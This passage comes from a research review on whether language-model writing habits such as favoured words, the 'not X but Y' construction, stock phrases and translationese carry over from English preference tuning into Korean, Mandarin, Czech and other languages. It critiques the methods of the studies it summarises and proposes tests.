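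The difference is statistically clear but small, and the measure is crude. It rates "emphasize" as more similar to the Dutch *afwerken* ("to finish", 0.65) than to its actual equivalent, *beklemtonen* (0.47). It also can't distinguish between the two predictions, because a formal English word would probably be closer than a random one to a list of formal Spanish words, even if the list did not contain its translation.

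### Limits of the 34-language study

The very top of each list looks much less alike. These are the ten highest-ranked words in three languages, with the Spanish and French ones translated:

| Language | Ten highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| English | additionally, emphasize, revolutionize, revitalize, captivated, conservationist, streamline, firsthand, personalize, introspective |
| Spanish | witnesses, organizations, indelible, studies, analysts, teams, multidisciplinary, reintegration, companies, intensification |
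| French | captivate, increased, geopolitical, skilfully, impartiality, duality, poignant, compromising, reassessment, palpable |

Only "captivate" is on two of these lists. The scoring explains part of the mismatch. Juzek ranked only words with at least 20 model uses, and any such word that journalists never used scores at least $\log(20.5/0.5) = 3.71$. Rare words therefore displace common ones. "Importance" appeared in 68 human continuations and 2,684 model ones, yet its score of 3.67 is too low for the English top ten.

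Six of the Spanish entries also look like errors. They are plurals of everyday words, such as *organizaciones*, that supposedly never occur in the journalists' half of 100,000 news sentences. The software probably failed to reduce some plurals to their singular form. The lists of 200 words are therefore better evidence than the top tens.

AI models do not share a single set of favoured words, even in English. Juzek compared English rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rerunning GPT-4.1 mini with different random seeds gave a correlation of 0.96 with the original ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave 0.85 and Google's Gemini Flash only 0.46. The lists for the other 33 languages therefore describe GPT rather than AI models in general.

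Researchers could use this disagreement to test carry-over. If English tuning determines a model's favoured words in Spanish, Gemini's favoured Spanish words should resemble its own favoured English words more than they resemble GPT's Spanish ones. Juzek reports the comparison between model families only for English.

The lists could also resemble each other without any carry-over, because the task requires the model to guess. Unlike a journalist reporting on a minister, the model has no information about what she announced, so it has to complete the sentence with something that would suit almost any minister, such as that she emphasized the importance of cooperation. In English, the words whose counts grew most include "authority" (from 230 to 2,818) and "aim" (from 112 to 2,664), which are useful for this kind of filler. A model without preference tuning would also have to guess, in every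 language.

Filler cannot fully explain the overuse of these words in English. An earlier study identified 27 words as typical of AI in scientific writing, and 22 of them, including "crucial" and "align", were also overused in the English news continuations. Juzek and Ward also found large differences between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 when both continued the same abstracts, even though both had to guess what came next.

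The 34-language study has no such base model, so it cannot attribute any of its lists to preference tuning. Juzek suggests that preferences learned from English-dominant feedback may spread to related words in other languages, but also names English-heavy pretraining and shared representations as possible contributors. A base model would be easy to add for an open model family. Let $\ell_T$, $\ell_B$ and $\ell_H$ be the shares of tuned, base and human continuations that contain a word. The human share then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

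$$\log\frac{\ell_T}{\ell_H} - \log\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_H} = \log\frac{\ell_T}{\ell_B}$$

The result measures what post-training added to the word's use, and most of the effect of guessing would cancel too.

### Korean journal abstracts, 2018 to 2026

Lee collected 398,296 Korean-language abstracts published in 2,282 journals between 2018 and August 2026. For each word, Lee fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts containing it from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to later years. The word's excess is its actual share minus the share expected from the line. When Lee repeated the calculation for 2022, fitting the line to the earlier years, the largest excess among verbs, adjectives and similar style words was only 0.7 percentage points.

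In 2026, the Korean verb 시사하다 (*sisahada*, "suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, against an expected 5.3%. Plainer words declined; 알아보다 (*araboda*, "look into"), for example, appeared in 1.3%, against an expected 5.7%.

The Korean abstracts showed no change in 2023 and began to shift in the second half of 2024. The English abstracts of the same articles had already changed in 2023, when "insights" appeared in 1.9% of them, compared with an expected 0.5%. This lag of about a year doesn't show when the models acquired their Korean habits, because Korean researchers may simply have started using chatbots for English first.

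Published text is also an imperfect guide to models because people pick up the words themselves. In the news data, the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, but in Korean they became 22.2% less common. Lee points out that the Korean news data end just as the academic shift begins, and that the news and academic word lists barely overlap.

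Model-written abstracts are therefore more direct evidence of the models' habits. Lee generated 1,437 with five models, all from 2019 articles so that the topics predate ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of abstracts containing each word. The model columns cover abstracts written from a title and about as long as real ones. EXAONE 3.5 is a Korean-English model that LG AI Research released in December 2024, and the other two models in the table date from 2026.

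| Word | Real, 2019 | Real, 2026 | GPT-5.6-luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | EXAONE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 시사하다 "suggest" | 5 | 22 | 27 | 41 | 27 |
| 확인되다 "be confirmed" | 6 | 21 | 41 | 33 | 20 |
| 규명하다 "elucidate" | 4 | 14 | 21 | 35 | 2 |
| 단순하다 "mere" | 2 | 12 | 31 | 20 | 12 |
| 넘다 "go beyond" | 3 | 12 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 기여하다 "contribute" | 4 | 8 | 6 | 20 | 72 |
| 강조하다 "emphasize" | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 53 |
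| 구조적 "structural" | 3 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 알아보다 "look into" | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each model column is based on only 60 or 100 abstracts, so a figure near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 to 12 points. Even so, all three models used "suggest" far more often than researchers did in 2019, and none used "look into". The Korean habit is therefore real, and it appears in models from companies in two countries.

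The models add these words mainly when they write or rewrite text. When asked only to polish real 2019 abstracts, two OpenAI models raised the share containing "suggest" from 9% to 10% in one case and 11% in the other. When asked to rewrite the same abstracts as if they were rough drafts, GPT-5.6-luna raised the share to 23% and Claude to 27%.

"Structural" is an exception. It had the third-largest excess in real abstracts, but no model used it in more than 6% of its abstracts under any instructions. Its rise may come from models that Lee did not test, or from a change in how Korean academics write. Either cause could also explain some of the smaller increases.

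### Were the abstracts translated from English?

Lee tested whether the favoured Korean words became common because authors used a model to write in English and then translated the result. That would make the shift a by-product of translation rather than a preference in the model's own Korean. As the words spread, several features that Korean style guides and translators associate with translated text became less common. Between 2019 and 2026, the share of abstracts with the phrase 에 의해 ("by", as in "by the committee") fell from 7.9% to 5.7%, the share with the explicit plural marker 들 fell from 57.8% to 32.9%, and the share with the sentence ending 것이다 fell from 28.1% to 12.9%.

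This is weaker evidence against translation than it appears. Lee also had models translate the English abstracts of 2019 articles into Korean, and most of these features were rarer in the translations than in the Korean abstracts published that year. The plural marker appeared in 37% of OpenAI's translations and 46% of Claude's, so more machine translation would also produce the decline seen in real abstracts. Only 에 의해 is evidence against translation, since it appeared in 11% of OpenAI's translations and 13% of Claude's.

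The vocabulary of those translations is better evidence. Lee compiled a set of 47 words that were rare before 2023 and had clearly risen by 2026. At least one of them appeared in 60% of real 2026 abstracts, against an expected 27%. The same was true of only 31% to 34% of the models' translations, but 61% to 70% of the normal-length abstracts they wrote from a title. Translation by these models would therefore have produced little of the new vocabulary.

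The favoured words also spread in articles with no sign of AI in their English abstracts. In 2026, 47% of those articles had at least one of the 47 words in their Korean abstract, up from about 24% before 2023. A model probably wrote some of the English abstracts without using any of the English words on Lee's list. After allowing for this, Lee estimates that the Korean words were 30% to 66% as common when no model was used for the English abstract as when one was. The range is wide, but even 66% would show a clear link between the two languages.

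### Translation or register?

Lee concludes that the Korean words reflect a formal register, and that only "emphasize" directly matches the English favourites. Many of the verbs that became more common are Sino-Korean, meaning they have Chinese roots, and play a role similar to that of Latin-derived words in English. Twelve of these verbs together occurred 0.40 times per abstract in 2022 and 1.11 times in 2026. Ten plainer expressions, most of them native Korean, fell from about 1.1 to 0.80. Lee compares the new vocabulary to that of a careful non-native writer trying to sound academic.

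But Lee compared the Korean words mainly with "delve", "underscore", "intricate" and "showcase", which are favourites of older models. The English abstracts in the same study offer closer matches:

- "Findings" had the largest excess of any English word in 2026, at 34.3 percentage points. In Korean, the phrase for "these results" rose from 1.8% of abstracts in 2019 to 10.6%, alongside the verb for "suggest". Together they make the Korean version of "these findings suggest".
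- "Merely" appeared in 7.1% of the English abstracts in 2026, although the earlier trend implied almost none. The Korean phrase 단순한 X를 넘어 ("beyond a mere X") rose from 0.12% in 2022 to 4.93%.

Because these abstracts come from the same articles, a model may have translated some of the English phrases from Korean, but translation is unlikely to explain all of them. The English shift came first, and "these" rose similarly in biomedical papers that Lee used to check a statistical method. By December 2025, the word appeared in 50.3% of those papers, against an expected 33.5%.

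"Beyond a mere X" is also hard to explain by register alone. Its verb, 넘다, is an ordinary native Korean word, so a preference for Sino-Korean vocabulary would not favour it. Like "not merely X", the phrase is used to dismiss a modest description and introduce a grander one. If the habit did carry over from English, the model kept the rhetorical move and worded it in normal Korean.

Changes between generations of models are consistent with this. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used the Korean verbs for "contribute", "emphasize" and "explore" in 77%, 35% and 33% of its abstracts. GPT-5.6-luna used them in 6%, 4% and 2% of its abstracts of realistic length. All three verbs also became less common in published Korean abstracts between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, the share of English abstracts with at least one of 33 well-known AI words, such as "delve", fell from 41% to 32%.

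The three Korean verbs did not become less formal in those two years, so a preference for formality alone cannot explain why newer models dropped them. A change in training that affected both languages could explain it. Developers might have changed only their English preference data, but they might equally have revised their Korean data at the same time. Lee adds that words chosen because they peaked in 2024 would tend to fall back somewhat anyway.

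The two predictions also overlap, because the English habit is partly a preference for formal words. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) compared human and model-written English and found that models favour words such as "situated" and "significant" over "important", "biggest" and "say". A model that had learned from English feedback to avoid plain words could do the same in Korean, replacing "look into" with "elucidate" even though "elucidate" does not translate any particular English favourite. The Korean verb for "emphasize" fits both predictions, since it translates an English favourite and is also a formal Sino-Korean word.

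Vietnamese adds a little support for the idea that the favoured words have similar meanings across languages. In a study of 47,165 abstracts from 2019 to 2025, Lee found *nhấn mạnh* ("emphasize") in 4.0% of those from 2025, against an expected 0.4%. Words for "key" and "mechanism" also rose, about a year after their Korean counterparts. But the Vietnamese data are much noisier. In 2022, before chatbots could have had an effect, the phrase for "this article" exceeded its trend by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for "emphasize" in 2025. The ratios of actual to expected share look stronger. "Emphasize" reached 11.3 times its expected share in 2025 and "optimize" 9.5 times, while no style word exceeded four times in the 2022 check. But the phrase for "artificial intelligence" reached 7.6 times, so a high ratio can also reflect a change of topic. Lee also had no model-written Vietnamese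 abstracts for comparison.

The word counts best fit a mixture of the two forms. Models favour words for some of the same meanings across languages, above all "emphasize", along with formal words particular to each language. English preference tuning could produce that mixture, but so could pretraining or Korean examples written by earlier chatbots. Testing an open model tuned only on English preference pairs would help to separate these explanations. If the tuning made the Korean verb for "emphasize" more common but not the verb for "elucidate", it would have carried over particular meanings. If it made both verbs more common and the verb for "look into" rarer, it would have carried over a register. If it changed none of them, the Korean habit would probably have another source.

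## Sentence patterns and register in Mandarin and Czech

A construction such as "not X but Y" is a harder test of carry-over than a favoured word because its grammatical words differ between languages. The Mandarin form is *bushi X, ershi Y* (不是 X，而是 Y). Peng and colleagues measured how often models use it, how often the context calls for it, whether graders like it and at which stages of training it becomes more common. The main evidence for Czech is an older, broader comparison of registers, the styles used in settings such as news or fiction.

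### Which uses the context calls for

Peng and colleagues classify each use by asking four questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the use defective? It is if it conflicts with the facts, attributes a view to someone who does not hold it, or makes the text harder to follow.
2. Do X and Y form a real contrast, with Y replacing X?
3. Does anything in the context, apart from the sentence itself, give a reason to reject X?
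4. Does rejecting X add something that the text has not already settled?

A use that is not defective is substantive if the answers to questions 2 to 4 are all yes. If any of them is no, the use is optional, meaning correct but unneeded.

Two sports texts from the study illustrate the difference. In a victory speech written for a swimmer long troubled by injury, the swimmer says that what comes to mind is not touching the wall at the finish but all the mornings of the past few years. A new champion would naturally think of the finish, and the injuries give this one a reason to think of the mornings instead, so the use is substantive. The other text, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, attributes the title not to Messi finally winning but to his giving more than twenty years for this redemption. Nobody had reduced the title to winning, so the use fails the third question and is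 optional.

### How often models use the construction

Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and assembled human texts for comparison, including online answers, exam answers and student essays. The table gives the average density across four kinds of task.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.942 | 1.0 |
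| GLM | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| Gemini | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GPT | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Qwen | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 8.68 | 9.2 |

The human rate is based on only 38 uses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. Even GLM's rate is well above that range. The people were not answering the same prompts as the models, which weakens the comparison. But the search of the human texts also counted forms without a comma, which the search of the models' answers missed, so the real gap may be larger.

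The habit exists in English too. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, including "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often as people did in web articles. But the ranking in Mandarin is not clear evidence that the habit comes from English. Chinese companies made both the models that use the construction most, DeepSeek and Qwen, and the one that uses it least, GLM. These companies may use more Chinese preference data than American ones do, but they do not publish enough to check this, and their models may also have learned from the output of American models.

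Peng and colleagues classified 307 model uses as optional (162, or 52.8%), substantive (141) or defective (4). In 74 of the optional cases, nothing in the context gave a reason to reject X, and in another 86 the correction added nothing new. These redundant uses came at a median of 86% of the way through the answer, compared with 34% for substantive uses. A third of the redundant uses followed a summary phrase, so models often seem to repeat a contrast when they summarize.

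With only 33 human uses, a third of them optional, the difference from the models is only just statistically significant (p is about 0.03 by a simple test). The labelling also differed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model uses and people reviewed its labels, while the AI system Codex labelled the human uses without human review.

There is also a problem with the reported reliability of the labels. For the 77% agreement between the two human annotators, the paper gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.077 and calls it moderate, but on the scale it cites, moderate means 0.41 to 0.60. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

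$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With $p_o = 0.77$, a kappa of 0.077 requires $p_e = 0.75$. Both people would have had to favor the same label, each using it for about 85% of the cases. If they had instead used the labels in the same proportions as in the full sample, $p_e$ would be 0.49 and kappa would be 0.55, a moderate value. The printed kappa is therefore probably a mistake. If it is correct, the two people agreed barely more often than chance would predict and used the labels in very different proportions from Claude, so the 52.8% would mean little. The density figures do not depend on these labels.

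### What reward models and judges prefer

To find out whether graders encourage the construction, Peng and colleagues edited the models' answers. One version reversed the order to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Five reward models then scored the versions. The table includes only pairs that another language model had rated equal in general quality, and it leaves out ties in the reward models' scores.

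| Reward model | Preferred the original to "Y, not X" | Preferred the original to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Each percentage is based on 41 to 57 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly 12 to 15 points. Three of the reward models clearly preferred "not X but Y" to the reversed order, including among uses classified as optional. But both versions contain a contrast, so a model trained on this preference alone would learn only which order to use. The comparison with Y alone is more relevant to overuse. Three models favoured the original in that comparison, though it was also longer and contained more information. Editing may also have made some sentences less natural, which would favour the original in both comparisons.

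Two LLM judges compared the same versions on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 a slight preference for the original. When nothing in the context gave a reason to reject X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still preferred the original to Y alone, with an average score of 0.630, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.519, barely above a tie. Neither judge favored the construction more when the context did give a reason; Claude's score for those cases was 0.632. In the Messi commentary, the judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

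Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the original labels, so it could identify an unneeded contrast when the questions directed it to look for one. But it did not penalise the contrast when judging the answer as a whole. The reward models did slightly better. Taken together, they scored the contrast higher relative to Y alone when it was needed, but by only 0.015 standard deviations.

A developer who used such graders on Mandarin answers could therefore create the habit without any English pairs. The graders themselves may or may not have learned the preference from English. It would not be a simple copy of the preferences in the English datasets discussed earlier, where GPT judges were slightly less likely to choose answers with "not X but Y". However, those were different judges, comparing whole answers that differed in many other ways.

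### Training stages and the Tülu data

The closest thing to a direct test of carry-over in Mandarin uses open models that developers released at several stages of training. Peng and colleagues gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how the density changed from one stage to the next, for prompts that both checkpoints answered. These densities are based on all characters, including Latin letters and spaces, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

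| Model family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO version tested |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO version tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO version tested |

Density rose at all seven steps, and it rose more at DPO than at SFT in both families with a DPO version. But the increases are small. Tülu's increase of 0.154 per 10,000 characters is one extra use in about 65,000 characters.

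The preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are public, so Peng and colleagues could check whether Mandarin pairs had taught the models the construction:

| Preference data | Pairs | Chosen answers with the construction | Rejected answers with it | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 | 0.95 (0.67 to 1.33) |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 | 1.04 (0.84 to 1.29) |

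Chosen answers contained the construction more often in both datasets, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the answers' length and their share of Chinese characters. Even before adjustment, the difference in Tülu, 86 against 75, was small enough to be due to chance. The two datasets are also not independent, because almost all of Tülu's prompts appear in OLMo's data.

The construction became more common in Mandarin after DPO, although hardly any of the pairs contained it and those that did showed no clear preference for it. Something else in the data must have caused the rise. Most of the data are in English, so this is roughly what we would expect to see if the habit carried over from English.

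However, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that in Tülu 3's English pairs, answers containing the English version of the construction were less likely to be chosen. If that preference had carried over directly, the Mandarin construction should have become rarer. The pairs did slightly favour "not only X but Y" and "rather than", so a more general preference for contrast could have carried over. But Tülu's use of "rather than" in English did not clearly rise after DPO, and it would be odd for a habit to carry over to Mandarin without becoming more common in English.

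Several other explanations also fit the rise:

- Answers may have become longer. Density already allows for length, but redundant uses cluster near the end of an answer, so a model that starts adding long conclusions would use the construction more often per character.
- The models may have become more fluent. *Bushi X, ershi Y* is ordinary Mandarin, and a model that starts with poor Mandarin might use it more as its writing improves.
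- The models may have answered in Chinese more often. An English answer to a Chinese prompt adds many characters to the total but cannot contain the Mandarin construction, so fewer such answers would raise the density.
- Cut-off answers affect some of the results. The analysis kept answers that had run into the length limit, and leaving them out turns OLMo's increase from base to SFT into a decrease.

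The open models rarely use the construction, which gives some support to the fluency explanation. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate, and the highest rate was only 1.41. Much of the density in the MiMo family came from concentrated repetition. DPO may therefore have increased the construction's use in Mandarin without causing overuse. The models whose training outsiders can trace do little to explain why DeepSeek uses the construction nine times as often as people do.

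Peng and colleagues describe this training evidence as observational. To test for carry-over, researchers could remove every pair containing Chinese text from Tülu's data, repeat DPO, and count the construction in complete Mandarin answers of similar length. If the construction still became more common, the likely cause would be English tuning rather than fluency gained from Chinese pairs.

### Register in Czech and English

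Counting one construction can miss a broader change of style. The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measures such changes in English and Czech with multidimensional analysis, a method developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. A program counts features such as pronouns, verb tenses and passives. Statistical analysis then groups features that tend to occur together into dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative. The English version uses 67 features and six dimensions, and the Czech version uses 137 features and eight dimensions.

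The researchers gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and asked them to continue in the same style. They then compared each model's continuation with the original text's. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0, so the results may not hold for current systems.

For each dimension $d$, the score is

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}(I_d)}$$

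where $\overline{\Delta v_d}$ is the average difference between the real and generated continuations, and $\text{SE}(I_d)$ is the standard error of the differences between the two halves of the human texts. If a model's texts differed by 0.8 points on average and the standard error were 0.04, the score would be 20. A model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its squared scores on all dimensions.

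The models' style differed from human style much more in Czech than in English. Claude 3 Opus had the best (lowest) score in Czech, close to 40, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher than that. The best model in English, the base version of Llama 3.1, differed from the real continuations about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The Czech total adds up eight dimensions instead of six, and it comes from 676 texts instead of 500, which makes the standard error smaller. If texts varied equally in both languages and models strayed equally far on every dimension, the Czech scores would still be about a third higher, which is too little to explain the whole gap.

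The size of the Czech shifts doesn't establish their cause, because a model that writes poor Czech would also score badly. Their direction is a little more informative, since most models moved the same way. Their Czech became more cohesive and factual and addressed the reader less, while their English became more informational and explicit. These changes seem similar, but the dimensions can't be matched one to one because they come from separate analyses of each language.

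### An English assistant prompt and Czech text

One comparison in the *Benchmark* directly tests whether English text can change a model's Czech style. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue the Czech texts twice, once with a short instruction and once with the long English system prompt that OpenAI had used to set up ChatGPT as an assistant. The long prompt made the style of the Czech continuations more like that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the shift was fairly even across genres. The same happened in English.

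The English prompt therefore seems to have brought out an assistant style that the model could express in either language. This fits the idea that models share part of their assistant persona between languages. But the prompt did not make the model's Czech less human-like overall. With the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked in the best quarter of the Czech results but near the bottom in English.

The experiment also tested the effect of a prompt rather than of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been through post-training, possibly with some Czech data, so the result shows only that English words could activate a style the model had already learned. Even the short instruction was in English, because some models did not respond properly to Czech ones, so the benchmark has no Czech results for chat models under purely Czech instructions.

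The task may also hide habits that are common in ordinary chats. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that a long human passage already supplies the style the model needs, so continuing it mostly tests what the model learned in pretraining. They recommend describing the situation and letting the model choose a suitable register. If they are right, the benchmark could underestimate the effects of preference tuning in both languages.

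### Stock phrases in Czech

Some habits appear even in these continuations. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) describe the texts behind the benchmark and count their most common phrases. In English, "a testament to the" occurred 163 times per million words in the models' texts and never in the human ones. It was rare or absent in base models' output but appeared in that of tuned models from several companies. The researchers suggest that developers tune models on text from other models, which would pass such phrases along.

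In Czech, the models' most frequent four-word sequence, *a to je to* ("and that is the"), came largely from Gemini models repeating themselves. Other phrases were spread more evenly across models. *Ať už jde o* ("whether it is about") and *je důležité si uvědomit* ("it is important to realize") each occurred about 71 times per million words. Neither is among the ten most common four-word sequences in the human corpus, and the tenth occurs 7.4 times per million, so the models used both phrases at least nine times as often as the human writers did.

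The genres don't match exactly, since the human list contains conversational phrases such as "I think that" and the models continued only written texts. Still, "it is important to realize" closely resembles the English "it is important to note", a familiar chatbot phrase. The Czech phrase would be a good candidate for carry-over if researchers could show that tuning made it more common.

### The missing Czech base model

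To show that, Milička and colleagues would need a base model that writes usable Czech, and the benchmark had none. They report that davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, repeated itself in Czech at the most predictable setting and produced something like nonsense poetry at the normal one. Neither the base nor the tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B produced usable continuations.

The *Benchmark* therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, in which the model continues a text without chat instructions, as its Czech base model. But this version had also been instruction-tuned. Its output differed from human Czech about as much as the chat version's did, but because both are tuned, comparing them doesn't show the effect of tuning. The *Benchmark* acknowledges that "no truly functional base model exists" for Czech.

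This gap affects the argument for carry-over in smaller languages generally. In English, the best evidence that post-training causes overuse of words such as "underscore" came from comparing base and tuned models. If a base model cannot write coherent Czech, a similar comparison mixes two changes, because tuning may both improve the model's Czech and alter its style. Using a tuned model as the baseline avoids the incoherence but removes much of the effect researchers want to measure.

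The gap may now be closing. *BenCzechMark* (2025) describes a Czech-centred model with 7 billion parameters, made by continued pretraining on a large Czech corpus. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) is more convenient for comparison because its developers released both base and tuned versions and trained the model to cover all 24 official EU languages, including Czech. But the tuned version learned from synthetic instructions in many languages, so comparing the two would measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

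Researchers could test whether English preference tuning alone affects Czech phrasing by tuning a EuroLLM model on only English preference pairs and counting phrases such as *je důležité si uvědomit* before and after. Zhang and colleagues have already done this kind of tuning, using EuroLLM's own English answers, but they measured test scores and did not count phrases.

### English sentence structures before and after tuning

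Another way around the problem is to measure the probability a model assigns to a given sentence, which doesn't require the model to write anything. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *I play of the cello* to test whether models apply English sentence structures to other languages. French speakers, for example, say *je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello". A learner who follows the English pattern might say *je joue le violoncelle*, which is wrong.

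The researchers built 5,583 pairs of sentences like these, covering English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. Each pair expresses the same meaning with a native structure and with one borrowed from another language. They scored each sentence $S$ with a measure called SLOR:

$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log p(S) - \log p_{\text{uni}}(S)}{|S|}$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, $p_{\text{uni}}(S)$ is the probability expected from the frequency of its individual words or tokens, and $|S|$ is its length. The formula keeps a sentence from scoring higher merely because it is short or uses common words. The model fails a pair if it scores the borrowed structure higher than the native one.

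Nakai and colleagues tested 39 models and found that most failed much less often in English than in the other languages. Models with more training in one of those other languages did better in it. To check whether English has a special influence, the researchers also wrote Japanese sentences with structures borrowed from the other five languages. The models were worse at rejecting the English structures than the others, even when the meanings matched and native speakers strongly preferred the Japanese form. General weakness in Japanese would not explain that difference.

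Instruction tuning was only weakly associated with these results. English-centred models from different families also tended to do poorly on the same pairs, with rank correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84. Both findings suggest that much of the English influence on sentence structure comes from pretraining, which differs less across these models than their tuning methods do. If so, a Mandarin or Czech sentence that follows an English pattern is weak evidence of carry-over from preference tuning.

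The result may not extend to rhetorical habits. The test covers everyday expressions for which one structure is clearly more natural, such as those for playing an instrument or feeling pain. But "not X but Y" is correct in both English and Mandarin, and preference tuning could change how often a model uses it while leaving the model's grammar almost untouched.

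## Translationese as a rival explanation

If a model's German is full of English patterns, some of its apparent rhetorical habits may be traces of English rather than effects of preference tuning. Linguists have studied such traces in translations since the 1980s, and researchers now look for them in text that chatbots write directly in other languages.

### How researchers measure translationese

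Martin Gellerstam introduced the term "translationese" in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann repeat his classic example in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026). English often combines an adjective with "thing", as in "a silly thing happened". A literal translator writes *en fånig sak hände*, while a Swedish author would more naturally write *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). Both are grammatical, but the first construction is more common in translations than in original Swedish.

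Translations can show interference, meaning traces of the source language. They also tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than original texts, but this is true whatever language they come from, so only interference points to English in particular.

Most methods for detecting translated text avoid content words, which would mainly reveal the topic, and use features that writers rarely notice. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, list how well each feature separated original from translated text in earlier work. Accuracy was 65% using average sentence length and 72% using variety of vocabulary, but reached 96% using the frequencies of function words such as "the", "of" and "also", and 98% using sequences of three parts of speech.

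A classifier can combine hundreds of these features. In its linear form, it computes

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $w_i$ is a weight learned from labelled texts and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "translated". In Valentini and colleagues' German classifier, *auch* ("also") has a weight of −0.327, the largest of any feature, so frequent use marks a text as original. *Äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200.

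Other recent methods need no hand-picked features. *Translationese-index* (2025) replaces yes-or-no classification with a graded score based on likelihood ratios. *Lost in Translation, and Found* (2026) reports that pretrained neural models detect translations very accurately from cues that people often cannot perceive.

### Model-written text in five languages

Valentini and colleagues applied their classifiers to text by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. For all but Pashto, the material was European Parliament speeches, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The models received the first sentence of a speech and continued it. For Pashto, the models wrote the openings of Wikipedia articles.

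The researchers trained each classifier only on human texts, half original and half translated. The classifiers labelled more than 99% of new human texts correctly in every language except Pashto, where accuracy was 87.5%. The researchers then compared the models' text with original speeches, human translations, machine translations, and texts the models had written in English that were then translated with Google Translate.

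The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's passages and 37.6% of Llama's as translated, although both models had written them directly in German. The Spanish figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The prompts may have raised these rates a little, because although native speakers wrote the instructions, the opening sentences came from English speeches and seem to have been machine-translated.

The English classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated. English text can't show interference from English, so something else must have triggered the label, possibly machine style. Chatbots, like translators, favour explicit and conventional wording, so a classifier trained to recognise translated text could mislabel theirs. If so, the German and Spanish rates also include some text labelled for its machine style, and they overstate the influence of English.

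Valentini and colleagues suggest noise in the data as another possible explanation. They repeated the experiment with a stricter collection of speeches only by confirmed native speakers. With it, the English classifier found little or no translationese in the models' English. The classifiers still labeled the German passages as translated 18 to 26 percentage points more often than the English ones. That difference is a better estimate of interference than the raw German rates, though using it assumes that machine style affects both classifiers equally.

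A result from Spanish shows more directly that a model's own style can affect the classifier. The classifier rated texts that Llama wrote in English and Google translated into Spanish as less translated than texts Llama wrote in Spanish. The researchers traced this to Llama using unusually few articles. Llama's texts contain *el* less than half as often as human texts do, and the classifier treats frequent *el* as a sign of translation.

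Greek and Pashto texts looked less translated than German and Spanish ones, although the models were trained on far less Greek and Pashto. If weak competence in a language caused translationese, the Greek and Pashto texts should have looked more translated. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain fewer translations into Greek and Pashto, or that English patterns are harder to suppress in languages that resemble English.

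The models mostly avoided conspicuous signs of translation such as *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators. A native speaker who read a sample of single sentences marked none of Gemini's German as translated. The sample had only about seven or eight sentences per source, and the annotators had co-written the paper. They credit preference tuning with removing the oddities that people notice. That is plausible, but they tested no base model, so the oddities may have been absent before tuning.

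### The English "accent" in French and Chinese

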